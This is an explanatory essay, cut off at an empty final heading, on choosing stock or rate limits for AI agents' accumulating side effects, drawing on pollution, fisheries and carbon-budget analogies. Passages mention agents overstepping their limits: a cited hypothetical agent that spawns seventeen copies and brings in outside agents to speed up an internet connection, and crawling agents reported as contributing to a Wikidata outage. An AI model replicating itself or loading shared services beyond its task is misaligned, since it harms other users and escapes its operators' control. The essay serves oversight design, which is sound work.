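# Stock limits versus rate limits for accumulating side effects of AI activity

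## What stock limits and rate limits are

A stock limit caps how much of an effect has built up. A rate limit caps how much of it anyone may add in a given period, such as a day or a year. Pollution control and fisheries use both kinds of limit. Both could also apply to AI side effects that build up over time, such as the money, accounts and computing power that AI systems gather, a firm's share of a market, and changes in what people believe.

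Activity can stay within a rate limit and still exceed a stock limit. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that plans and acts towards a goal largely by itself, open up to ten online accounts a day. If the agent opens ten every day, it never exceeds the rate limit, but after a year it holds 3,650 accounts. Under a stock limit of 500 accounts, it would have had to stop after day 50.

This invented case shows why the choice of limit matters. Someone reading the agent's log would find nothing odd, since every day looks like the first. Limiting sign-ups to ten a day may be enough if the company worries about the work of handling them. But if it worries about what somebody could do with thousands of accounts at once, such as swamping a public consultation, the rate limit only delays the point at which that many accounts exist.

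### A bath with a tap and a drain

The usual illustration is a bath. The stock is the amount of water in the bath at a given moment, measured in units of quantity such as litres. The rate, which economists call a flow, is how fast water runs from the tap, measured in quantity per unit of time, such as litres per minute. A stock limit caps how much water can be in the bath, and a rate limit caps how fast the tap can run.

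Limiting the flow from the tap does not by itself limit how high the water gets, because the level also depends on how fast the bath drains. At the same tap setting, a bath with a wide drain stays nearly empty, while a plugged bath eventually overflows. Slowing the tap on the plugged bath only delays the overflow. Similarly, at five new accounts a day, the agent would reach 3,650 in two years if none were closed.

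People often misjudge how a stock changes, even when they can see its flows. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. About 95% could say when the most people were entering and when the most were leaving. Only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. Neither answer needs any calculation, because the number of people in the store rises as long as the line for entering is above the line for leaving. The most common mistake was to pick the moment when the gap between the two lines was widest. They call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock moves in the same pattern as its flows. A manager who sees a flat line of ten new accounts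 a day and concludes that the situation is stable is making the same mistake.

"The accumulated amount" can mean either the standing level, which is the water in the bath now, or the cumulative total, which is all the water that has ever come out of the tap, including any that has since drained away. The two are equal while the plug is in. Once any water drains, they differ, and capping one is no longer the same as capping the other.

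Suppose the same agent closes each account 30 days after opening it. The number of accounts it holds rises to 300 and stays there, while the total it has opened keeps rising by ten a day. A cap of 500 on the standing level never stops this agent, but a cap of 500 on the cumulative total stops it after day 50, just as it would if the agent closed no accounts.

| After a year of ten accounts a day | Standing level | Cumulative total |
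|---|---|---|
| The agent closes no accounts | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| The agent closes each account after 30 days | 300 | 3,650 |

The better cap depends on whether closing an account undoes what the account did. If the danger lies in holding many accounts at once, the cap should apply to the standing level. If each account sends a thousand messages before it closes, the cumulative total is a better measure of the harm, because the messages stay sent. The drawback of a standing cap is that an agent can open, use and close accounts indefinitely. Under a cumulative cap, even an agent that closes its accounts eventually has to stop work, because closing them doesn't lower the total.

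Climate policy uses both kinds of limit. The London School of Economics explainer *What is meant by 'stock' and 'flow'?* compares greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to water, emissions to the taps, and removal by oceans and plants to a slow drain. A target for stabilising the amount of gas in the atmosphere applies to the stock, while a "carbon budget" applies to future emissions and is the total permissible under an agreed climate goal.

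The ceiling is the accumulated level of a side effect that must not be exceeded. It depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, and somebody has to set it before the choice between a stock limit and a rate limit makes sense.

### Where the distinction comes from

Environmental economists sort pollutants by whether they last. Noise is the standard example of one that does not. Its harm comes directly from the momentary flow, as Phaneuf and Requate (2023) write in *Accumulating Pollutants*. Withagen and Toman's *Accumulative Pollution, "Clean Technology," and Policy Design* lists pollutants that do last, including heavy metals, radioactive contamination and greenhouse gases. The damage from these depends on how much has built up and not yet broken down, so this year's emissions alone are a poor measure of this year's harm.

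Lasting side effects are also easier to neglect. As incomes grow, pollution that does immediate damage tends to rise and then fall, while pollution that accumulates keeps rising. Lieb's *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution* offers an explanation, using a model in which the accumulating pollutant does harm only in the future and one short-sighted government follows another. This is only a model, but anyone accountable for this quarter's AI deployment and not for conditions in five years would face the same temptation to neglect what accumulates.

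Fisheries managers face the same two questions in reverse, because the harm comes from removing fish. A stock limit is therefore the minimum population that must remain in the sea. (Fisheries managers also call a population of fish a "stock", which fits the general meaning well.) *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, from NOAA Fisheries, the agency that manages fishing in US federal waters, defines "overfishing" as an annual rate of catch that is too high and "overfished" as a population that is too small.

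The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries statute, defines both "overfished" and "overfishing" by the rate or level of fishing mortality. The federal guidelines in eCFR's *National Standards* distinguish the two "to avoid confusion", using "overfished" for the size of the population and "overfishing" for the removal of fish from it.

A population can fail one test and pass the other. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* lists 23 stocks as subject to overfishing and 42 as overfished at the end of 2024. Prolonged overfishing can make a population overfished, but so can disease, pollution, a changing climate or habitat loss. A rate limit on fishing therefore cannot guarantee the size of the population, which may be too small even when this year's catch is modest.

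Rates can be easier to measure than totals. Of the 522 stocks or groups of stocks that NOAA Fisheries manages, it knows the overfishing status of 372 but the overfished status of only 263. One likely reason is that managers can compare the catch with a limit every year, whereas estimating how many fish are left takes a scientific assessment. The same is probably true of AI. A log shows how many accounts an agent opened today, but someone has to check how many still exist. Easier measurement is a good reason to use rate limits, but it will probably also lead people to choose them sometimes where they don't fit.

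A stock limit is not always stricter than a rate limit. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse of the ten accounts example. Large shared filesystems cap how much data each user may store, which is a stock limit, but have little control over how fast a user sends requests. One agent searching a large folder tree can therefore overload the server that handles those requests and slow down everyone else without storing any more data. A storage quota can't prevent this, because the harm comes from the rate of requests rather than from accumulated data.

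### Agents, instances and small effects

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions include creating files, taking actions on the web and handing tasks to other agents. An instance is one running copy of such a system. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that each instance has its own state, memory and history, and counts each copy of an agent, and each helper the agent starts, as a separate instance.

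People also open accounts and fill up disks, and usually no one caps the total. There are three reasons to cap it for agents.

The first is speed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that on tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which works out at eight or nine tasks in the time a person needs for one. On Harvard's research computing cluster in July 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 3.53 commands a minute from agents and 0.17 from people. (The people who use agents may differ from those who do not, as they point out, so not all of that gap need come from the agents.)

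In the same measurements, agents also worked through nights and weekends, and the median agent process had been running for 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 for human sessions. An agent that kept up the median pace for all 7.5 days would issue about 38,000 commands. Few agents will be that steady, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. If one command in a thousand left behind something lasting, such as a stray file or an open account, a single agent would leave 38 of them in about a week, each too minor to merit attention on its own.

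Copying an agent multiplies the total that a per-instance limit allows. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a company can put one successful agent to work in many jobs at once, which no employer can do with a good employee. If the company in the opening example runs a hundred instances and limits each to ten accounts a day, it has permitted 365,000 accounts a year. A stock limit has the same problem. A limit of five hundred accounts per instance allows 50,000 across a hundred instances, and the total has no fixed limit if instances come and go and each new one starts from zero.

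It can be hard to say how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in agents built by other companies, and some of those no longer exist when the FBI arrives. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish, and that what looks like a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models. According to *AI Identity* (2026), anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, and nobody can enforce a rule that only one instance may exist without tying it to particular hardware. If a limit applies to "the agent", it may therefore be unclear what the limit covers.

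### The order of the task

Whoever sets a limit has five things to do. The order matters, because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Identify the stock. This means saying what accumulates and in what unit. For the agent with the accounts it might be accounts held, accounts ever opened, or messages sent from them, and these are different stocks with different ceilings. If nothing accumulates, as with the overloaded server, only the rate is left to limit.

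2. Learn how the stock fades or recovers. Some effects drain away by themselves, some go only if somebody undoes them, and some never go. Finding out which takes measurement over time, and a guess here will spoil everything that follows.

3. Choose the form. When an effect never fades, a rate limit with no end date carries the stock past any ceiling eventually, so the total needs a cap. When an effect fades steadily, a rate limit can hold the level down, provided somebody has matched it to the drain. Things that regrow, like fish, need catch rules that depend on how many remain. Sometimes both the total and the speed need a limit.

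4. Set the period, and decide whose activity counts. Ten accounts a day and 3,650 a year allow the same total, but the yearly version lets the agent open all of them on the first of January. The count may cover an instance, a user, a company or everyone together. On shared filesystems, Zheng and colleagues conclude that neither the process nor the user's account is the right unit, since every command an agent gives starts a fresh process and one user may run several agents.

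5. Apply the limit and check it. An agent can keep to a rate limit perfectly while the stock climbs, because the drain turned out slower than expected or because somebody else is adding to the same bath. For the agent with the accounts, a proper check means counting the accounts that exist, say once a month, as well as reading the log of how many it opened.

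## Finding out what accumulates and whether it can be undone

The first step in choosing a limit is to write down the activity, the effect it adds each time, the stock that this effect feeds, and the harm the stock does. For the agent in the opening example, the activity might be signing up for websites, the effect one new account per sign-up, the stock the number of accounts held, and the harm the power to swamp a public consultation. One activity often has several effects, which may feed different stocks or none.

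### One activity, several stocks

Web crawling is an example. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports on the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Its bandwidth for downloads of images, videos and similar files had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting images for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the nearest data centre has no copy of. The Centre for Humanitarian Data (2026), which runs a United Nations data site, reports sharper surges in 2025, of 20 to 30 times the usual demand on its servers.

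Server load depends on the rate of requests, so it falls almost as soon as a crawler stops. But whoever copied the files keeps them and can pass them on. A limit on requests per second therefore protects the servers but doesn't cap how many files are eventually copied. Wikimedia's media library holds 144 million files, and a crawler fetching ten a second would copy them all in under six months.

Load and copying can also come apart in the other direction, since fetching the same picture twice doubles the load and adds nothing to what the crawler's owner holds. In the comments under the article by Mueller and colleagues, one reader wondered whether the bots would some day be "filled up" and stop. That seems unlikely to end the load, because several teams in one big company may each take the same data, as Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, point out. An agent that reads a page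 to answer one question and then discards it adds only load. The purpose of the crawling therefore matters. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose it could identify were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. (Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots.)

Crawling can also add to another stock that is easier to miss, the backlog of updates that servers have yet to apply. From 7 to 11 May 2026, heavy automated traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service, which people use to search Wikimedia's database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) relays Wikimedia's account, in which half of outside requests timed out at the peak and six servers, because of this backlog, gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia says that OpenAI's agents may have contributed.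 Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that after engineers limited the rate of requests, fewer timed out, but the update delay kept growing. The engineers had missed one of the crawlers, so the load had not fully ended and this was not a clean test. Still, anyone watching only the timeouts would have thought the problem was easing.

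| What crawling adds | Stock it feeds | Harm | After the crawler stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | None | Slow pages, timeouts | Ends almost at once |
| Delays to updates | Updates waiting | Out-of-date answers | Shrinks as servers catch up |
| Copied files | Copies that others hold | Reuse without credit, so fewer new contributors | Stays |

### How stocks go down

The level of a stock depends on how much leaves as well as how much enters. Stocks differ in how the amount leaving depends on the level. The invented figures below show how much leaves in a week at three levels.

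| Pattern of removal | At 100 | At 500 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant fraction (10%) | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed capacity | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Removal that weakens | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Stock that feeds itself (10%) | grows by 10 | grows by 50 | grows by 100 |

The first two patterns share a formula, given in the course notes *Regulation Over Time*. The stock in each period is β times the previous period's stock, plus new emissions, where β is the share that persists. If β is 1, nothing fades, as with copied files. If β is 0, everything is gone by the next period, so nothing accumulates. In the table's second row, β is 0.9, so a tenth of the stock disappears each week.

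When a stock can be cleared only up to a fixed amount per day, it behaves like a queue. Suppose a team of human reviewers can check 40 pieces of agents' work a day. The team keeps up if the agents submit 39, but if they submit 50, the queue grows by ten a day and reaches 300 after a month. The team then needs seven and a half days to clear it, even if the agents stop submitting work. Doubling the queue doubles the time needed to clear it, whereas a stock that fades by a constant fraction halves in the same time whatever its size. Companies that rely on human review will probably see this pattern often, because agents work much faster than people.

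Removal can also weaken as the stock grows. Withagen and Toman model pollutants that living things break down, but that poison those organisms at high enough levels. In one version of their model, removal falls steadily as pollution builds up, until the environment permanently loses its capacity to remove it. In the table's fourth row, removal is 50 minus a twentieth of the stock, so it balances additions of 30 a week when the stock is 400. If the stock starts at 410, removal is only 29.5, so the stock grows and removal weakens further until it stops. If the stock starts at 390, it shrinks to zero with the same additions.

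A steady rate can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on where the stock started. Withagen and Toman find the same instability in a fixed pollution tax, which is one reason they favour controls on quantity in such cases. They also allow for removal that rises and then falls as the stock grows. For example, volunteer moderators might work harder when bad posts increase but quit when there are too many.

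Some stocks grow even when nothing is added from outside. An agent that invests $1,000 at 5% a month and reinvests the returns has about $1,800 after a year. Computing power that an agent uses to earn more computing power would grow the same way. A rate limit that counts only additions from outside does not cover this growth.

### Telling the patterns apart

The cleanest test is to stop the activity and count what is left at least three times. Suppose there are 800 items when the agent stops and 400 ten days later. If a constant fraction disappears each day, about 200 will remain on day 20. If somebody is clearing a fixed 40 a day, none will remain. If removal is slower when there are more items, it will speed up as the stock shrinks and finish before day 20. A count still close to 400 on day 20 suggests that half the items fade quickly and the other half hardly at all. With only two counts,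 this pattern is easy to mistake for steady fading. If the number rises after the agent has stopped, either the existing items are producing new ones or somebody else is adding them.

Often nobody can stop the activity, but logging the additions and counting the stock regularly is enough to calculate removals, which equal the additions minus the rise in the stock. If the stock goes from 400 to 430 in a week in which agents added 70 items, then 40 left. Repeating the calculation for a week when the stock is about 800 shows how removal varies with the level. 80 removals would suggest that a constant fraction leaves each week, 40 that removal has a fixed capacity, and 20 that removal is weakening.

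Counts taken while the stock is low are weak evidence of what happens when it is high. If removal rises with the stock and then collapses, it looks the same as healthy fading until the stock passes the level where removal peaks. Without another reason to trust the pattern, it is safer to assume that it holds only up to the highest level anyone has measured.

The log of additions can be wrong too. According to Novaknown, Wikimedia's engineers based their first limits in May on a sample of one request in 128, which missed a crawler that they found only by reading the logs by hand on the last day of the outage. Two months earlier, Tweed (2026) had reported in *New global API rate limits* that around 33% of requests to Wikimedia's APIs were unidentified. Counting the stock directly avoids some of these problems because the count includes additions from unidentified sources.

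Once it is clear that a constant fraction fades, two counts give the half-life, the time in which half the stock disappears:

half-life = days between counts × 0.693 ÷ ln(first count ÷ second count)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an agent has left 2,000 posts on a site when it stops, and 1,400 are still there after 30 days. The ratio is 1.43, its logarithm is 0.357, and the half-life is about 58 days. Leaving out the 0.693 gives a persistence time of 84 days. This is the time the stock takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size.

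Small errors matter when the two counts are taken close together. If the second count is 5% too high or too low, the half-life could be anywhere from 51 to 68 days. Waiting 90 days, by which time about 686 posts should remain, narrows that range to 56 to 61 days. If the agent is still posting, the second count should include only the survivors of the original 2,000 posts.

### Fading, reversal and recovery

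"It's reversible" can mean that the effect fades without help, that somebody could undo it with effort or money, or that the damaged system eventually recovers. Each of these needs a separate estimate.

Wikimedia's troubles include all of them. The load from a crawler goes away by itself. The same OpenAI agents also made test edits, almost all on practice pages, which stay until volunteers take the time to remove them. Recovery can take much longer. Novaknown cites a Wikimedia engineer who wrote in 2025 that repairing one earlier corruption of the query service's database had taken about 60 days. If an hour-long burst of traffic did that kind of damage, recovery would still take about two months, and one such burst a month would leave the service permanently under repair.

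The most common mistake is probably to treat a side effect that could be undone as if it were going away by itself. The agent with 3,650 accounts could close all of them, but until somebody makes it do so, the removal rate is zero, and whoever sets the limit should use that rate.

### When somebody plans to clean up

A planned clean-up, by contrast, does change how much an agent can safely add. *Managing the quality of a resource with stock and flow controls* (Keohane, Van Roy and Zeckhauser, 2007) studies a resource whose quality tends to decline, with some random variation. Its manager can slow the decline, with each further reduction costing more than the last, or pay a fixed sum to restore the resource to good condition. The best policy uses both, restoring the resource whenever its quality falls to a trigger point and slowing the decline less than would make sense if restoration were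 impossible.

When something can be restored, damage done today lasts only until the next restoration. For a bridge in Boston, for example, maintenance is worth more as the bridge ages, up to a point, and then less and less, since nobody needs to fill cracks in a bridge that is about to be replaced. The manager mostly holds quality steady when decline is slow or cheap to offset, but when decline is fast, it is better to let damage build up and clear it periodically.

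This depends on restoration being cheaper in bulk. At Harvard's chemistry department, shipping a 55-gallon drum of flammable waste cost $320, or about $6 a gallon, while shipping a 5-gallon container cost $95, or $19 a gallon. Keohane and colleagues find that if clean-up costs rise steeply with the amount to clear, restoration may never be worthwhile, and the only option is to slow the damage.

Their manager is free to choose how bad things may get. Here the ceiling is fixed in advance, so a clean-up can justify a higher rate but never a higher ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 500 accounts and none ever closes by itself. An agent that keeps opening accounts at a constant rate will eventually pass it. If somebody closes all the accounts every 30 days, the agent can open 16 a day, since the level peaks at 480. But if one clean-up is missed, the level passes 500 on day 32. Relaxing the limit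 just before a clean-up, as one can with the bridge, would also be unwise, because a short delay could then carry the stock past the ceiling.

Clean-ups also tend to start late. In an earlier version of their paper, Keohane and colleagues simulated the management of the California condor and found that restoration should begin when about 160 birds remain. Only a few dozen were left when the species was first listed as endangered in 1967. And for some stocks, no clean-up can be planned. A company can delete its own copy of a dataset, but it cannot delete the copies that strangers have made.

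### Holding back while learning

Uncertainty about how harmful an irreversible effect will be is a further reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explain why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the decision of when to develop a piece of wild land. Land left wild this year can still be developed next year, but development is permanent. If better information is coming, waiting preserves the chance to use it, and a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out the value of that chance.

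Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a dataset that its agents have gathered. Publishing now would earn $10,000 a year for two years, but there is an even chance that the data are harmful and would do $34,000 of damage in the second year. Publishing now is therefore worth $20,000 minus half of $34,000, or $3,000 on average. The company does better to wait a year, find out whether the data are harmful, and publish only if they are not, because it then has an even chance of earning $10,000, which is worth $5,000 on average.

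If the company could recall the data, it should publish at once. It would earn $10,000 in the first year and have an even chance of another $10,000 in the second, for an average of $15,000. Irreversibility alone reduces the value of publishing now from $15,000 to $3,000. The case for waiting also depends on somebody investigating during the year. If nobody does, the company knows no more at the end than at the start, so waiting gains it nothing and publishing now is the better choice.

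Charles Kolstad's *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) makes the opposing point about greenhouse gases, that prevention can be irreversible too. A power company that builds equipment to cut its emissions cannot get the money back if warming turns out milder than people feared, so the prospect of learning more is also a reason not to spend too much on prevention yet. Suppose the company in the example has to buy a $4,000 secure storage system in order to wait, and the system has no resale value. Waiting is then worth only $1,000, and the company should publish. If it could sell the system for what it paid, waiting would be the better choice again.

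Which argument is stronger depends on whether the side effect or the precaution is harder to undo. For most limits on AI agents, it is probably the side effect. If a cap limits how many files an agent may publish, somebody can raise it next year, and the main loss is the work the agent didn't do in the meantime. Kolstad's objection is stronger when the precaution means paying for something with no other use, such as a review team trained for a danger that may never appear.

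## Choosing a limit for effects that fade steadily or never

A stock that loses a constant fraction of itself in each period, or loses nothing at all, follows one short equation:

dS/dt = e − δS

Here S is the standing level, e is the rate of addition, and δ (delta) is the fraction of the stock that disappears per unit of time. The left side is how fast the level changes. While the stock is small, little disappears, so the level climbs almost as fast as anyone adds to it. The losses grow with the stock, and once they match the additions the level stops rising. That happens when S equals e/δ. From an empty start, the level at time t is

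S(t) = (e/δ)(1 − exp(−δt))

where exp is the exponential function, so exp(−δt) shrinks from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The level gets ever closer to e/δ without passing it. It therefore stays under a ceiling for good if e/δ is no higher than the ceiling, and this gives the sustainable rate:

sustainable rate = δ × ceiling

The persistence time is 1/δ, so dividing the ceiling by it gives the same answer. For example, if an agent's posts have a persistence time of 84 days and a site can tolerate 2,000 of them, the agent can add about 24 a day indefinitely. If that persistence time comes from two counts taken 30 days apart, a 5% error in the second count could put the true limit between 20 and 27 a day, so the careful choice is 20.

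### A ceiling of 1,000 units

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units and the stock starts at zero. In the first two rows below, δ is 0.1 a month, so the persistence time is ten months.

| Added per month | Fading | Level after 10 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | δ = 0.1 | 632 | Approaches 1,000 but never passes it |
| 150 | δ = 0.1 | 948 | Passes 1,000 after about 11 months |
| 100 | None | 1,000 | Keeps rising by 100 a month |
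| 50 | None | 500 | Reaches 1,000 after 20 months |

When the effect never fades, δ is zero, and so is the sustainable rate. Lowering the rate only delays the stock reaching its limit, though the delay may still be useful if somebody is working on a way to remove the stock.

For the fading effect, a cap on the cumulative total is safe but stricter than necessary. A cap of 1,000 would stop the activity at month 10, when only about 632 units remain. By month 20 only about 233 of those would be left, and the cap would still block further activity, even though 100 units a month could have continued safely forever.

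A cap on the standing level suits both effects that fade steadily and effects that never fade. It would let an agent add 1,000 units on the first day and then replace whatever fades. But it requires regular counts of the standing level. Where those are slow or expensive, the practical choice is usually between a rate limit and a cap on the cumulative total, since both need only a log of additions.

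### How long the activity will run

Both limits calculated from a log keep the stock under the ceiling if the estimate of how fast the effect fades is right. They forbid different amounts of harmless activity, and the difference depends on how long the activity lasts. For activity that lasts a time L, the highest safe constant rate is the sustainable rate divided by 1 − exp(−δL). The table applies this formula to the fading effect.

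| Activity runs for | Largest safe total at a constant rate | Total under a cap of 1,000 | Total under a limit of 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,051 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 months | 1,582 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 months | 3,157 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 months | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The two limits allow the same amount when the activity lasts as long as the persistence time. A cap on the total is the better choice if the activity will be much shorter than that, and a rate limit is better if it will be much longer. An effect that never fades has an infinite persistence time, so it always needs a cap on the total. When the two periods are about equal, each limit rules out more than a third of the amount that would be safe, so tracking the standing level may be worth the effort.

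The choice of limit depends on how long additions continue, whoever makes them. Suppose a company starts a new agent every Monday for five years, and each agent runs for a week and leaves posts that last for months. The activity lasts five years, so a rate limit covering all the agents together fits better than a cap on the total, even though a cap might seem to suit any one agent considered alone.

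A stock seldom starts from zero. If 600 units are already there and nothing fades, the cap on further additions has to be 400. If the stock fades at δ = 0.1, a limit of 100 a month is still safe, because the old units fade along with the new ones.

Misjudging how fast an effect fades is much more serious under a rate limit than under a cap on the total added. The standing level can never exceed that total, so the cap limits the level even if nothing fades. But under a rate limit of 100 a month, if δ is 0.05 and not 0.1, the level rises toward 2,000 instead of 1,000, and it passes 1,000 after about 14 months. Early counts give little warning, because after six months the level would be 518 instead of 451, a gap that a careless count could miss.

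A small permanent remainder has a similar effect. Suppose a tenth of the items never fade and the rest fade as before. At 100 a month, the fading part approaches 900 while the permanent part grows by ten a month, so the total passes 1,000 after about 21 months. No constant rate is sustainable, however low. The permanent part therefore needs a cap on its total, in addition to a rate limit on the fading part.

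### Two groups of greenhouse gases

Climate scientists have proposed this pair of limits. In *Equivalence of greenhouse-gas emissions for peak temperature limits*, Smith, Lowe and colleagues (2012) ran simulations with MAGICC, a simplified climate model. They found that the planet's peak temperature depends on the cumulative emissions of long-lived gases, including carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, and on the emission rate of shorter-lived gases such as methane. They also worked out how to convert between gases within each group, which lets researchers estimate the peak directly from any emissions scenario.

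They conclude that the world could stay within 2 °C of warming by capping total emissions of long-lived gases and the future emission rate of short-lived ones. *An alternative approach to comparing long- and short-lived emissions* (2014), a conference summary of this research, adds that the conversions allow countries to trade emissions within the long-lived or short-lived basket but not between them.

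The lifetimes of the gases explain the sorting. The IPCC's *AR6 Table 7.SM.7* (2021), from the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, gives methane a lifetime of 11.8 years and nitrous oxide 109 years. If temperatures peak in 50 years, about 1% of the methane emitted today will still be in the air then, along with 63% of the nitrous oxide. The table gives no single lifetime for carbon dioxide, which several processes remove at different speeds. But the warming from one year's carbon dioxide emissions lasts many centuries, according to *New use of global warming potentials* (Allen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2016).

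Nitrous oxide does fade, so whether it counts as long-lived depends on the length of the plan. Over a thousand years it would count as short-lived, like methane. The same goes for the side effects of AI agents, although this is an inference from the arithmetic, since these climate papers do not discuss AI. For example, posts that last a few months are long-lived for a one-week campaign but short-lived for a ten-year service.

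Timing matters for anything that fades. Methane emitted today affects peak warming less than methane emitted shortly before the peak, which is why Smith and colleagues propose a maximum for the *future* rate. For the same reason, the 2014 summary rejects the idea that early methane cuts buy time to delay cuts in carbon dioxide. Early methane cuts do slow warming in the meantime, which matters if the speed of warming also does harm. Similarly, a company may worry about how many agent-written posts will be online on election day. If the posts have a persistence time of 84 days, only about 1% of those written a year earlier will remain, while accounts that nobody closes will all remain.

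*A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) tests the two-group result. The paper uses MAGICC to calculate peak warming in a set of emissions scenarios that the IPCC had used, then predicts those peaks from simpler information. Predictions from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions alone had a typical error of 0.13 °C. Adding the average warming influence of everything else over the 20 years before the peak reduced the error to 0.021 °C. The conventional method, which converts every gas into its carbon dioxide equivalent and adds them up, had an error of 0.052 °C.

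The improvement is large, but some of it comes from fitting, because Allen and colleagues chose the weight on the other pollutants to match these same scenarios. They also calculated the weight separately by injecting carbon dioxide into the model, and the result was within 5% of the fitted weight, so the fit is probably not an accident. But this test and the work by Smith and colleagues use the same simplified model, so they are not independent.

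### Comparing a total with a rate

Long-lived and short-lived gases heat the same planet, so they share one ceiling, and more of one leaves less room for the other. The fading equation lets us compare the two. In the example with δ = 0.1, adding one unit a month indefinitely produces a standing level of ten units, which takes up as much room as ten permanent units added once. If permanent effects have already used 600 of the 1,000 units, 400 are left for the fading effect, so its sustainable rate is 40 units a month.

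Climate policymakers usually make the comparison using the 100-year global warming potential instead. This measure adds up the heating from one tonne of a gas over the 100 years after its release and divides by the same figure for carbon dioxide. Methane's value is about 28, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The measure works poorly when methane emissions are falling. Allen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the temperature then falls too, but the running total in carbon dioxide equivalents keeps growing, which wrongly implies further warming.

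Allen and colleagues (2016) proposed comparing a one-off release of carbon dioxide with a permanent change in the rate of methane emissions. An extra tonne of methane every year has about the same effect on peak warming as a single release of 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a figure found by multiplying methane's 100-year global warming potential, 28, by 100 years. The comparison works because both produce a nearly constant amount of extra gas in the air. In the bath analogy, tipping a bucket of water into a plugged bath and opening the tap slightly on a draining one can each raise the level by the same amount and keep it there. To stop further warming, methane emissions therefore need only stop rising, but net carbon dioxide emissions must fall to zero, which is also the sustainable rate when δ is zero.

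IPCC slides on emission metrics illustrate the difference with three countries. The first permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. The second cuts its carbon dioxide emissions by 1.35 billion tonnes a year, which the conventional measure treats as equal to the methane cut. The third makes a one-time cut of 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. After 100 years, all three have had a similar effect, but the second country does less to lower the peak because its savings build up slowly and many would come too late.

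In 2018 Allen and colleagues turned the comparison into a measure called GWP\*, which counts mainly changes in the rate of short-lived emissions. They spread each change over 20 years to reduce fluctuations in the figures. Constant methane emissions then count as roughly zero, and falling ones as negative.

*Is methane the 'climate culprit'?* (2024) reports an objection by Meinshausen and Nicholls (2022) that GWP\* introduces significant variability and may not fit existing climate policy. The paper also argues that GWP\* is a poor guide to action in an emergency, when warming over the next few years matters most.

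The method also gives a large emitter a score of about zero if its emissions stay constant, although its methane still keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. Applying the method to AI agents would create the same problem. A company whose agents have always kept 900 fading items under a ceiling of 1,000 would appear to add nothing, and a newcomer would be blamed for using the last 100. The measure can be used to predict how the level will change, but not to decide how much of the limit each company should get.

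### The remaining carbon budget

In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate a cap on total carbon dioxide emissions. From the start of 2026, the world could emit 130 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the world would reach that cap in a little over three years.

The estimate comes from a few steps of arithmetic. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues expect pollutants other than carbon dioxide to add 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C, so the allowance is about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion of these by the end of 2025, and a further 7 billion covers feedbacks such as thawing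 permafrost. (These rounded figures leave 140 billion, slightly more than the published 130.)

The budget assumes that other emissions also fall, including a cut of about half in methane between 2020 and 2050. It could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how much those emissions fall, and that difference is larger than the whole budget. A cap on the total of effects that never fade therefore means little unless the rate of effects that do fade is also set.

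The estimated carbon budget can shrink even without new emissions. It is now about 370 billion tonnes smaller than the IPCC's estimate from the start of 2020, and emissions since then account for only about 250 billion tonnes of the fall. Most of the rest comes from better estimates, mainly of how much warming will appear as cleaner air holds fewer particles that reflect sunlight. A lifetime cap on AI agents' lasting side effects would rest on much weaker evidence, so whoever sets one should expect to revise it and would be wise to hold back some of the allowance at first.

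### Whether each year needs its own quota

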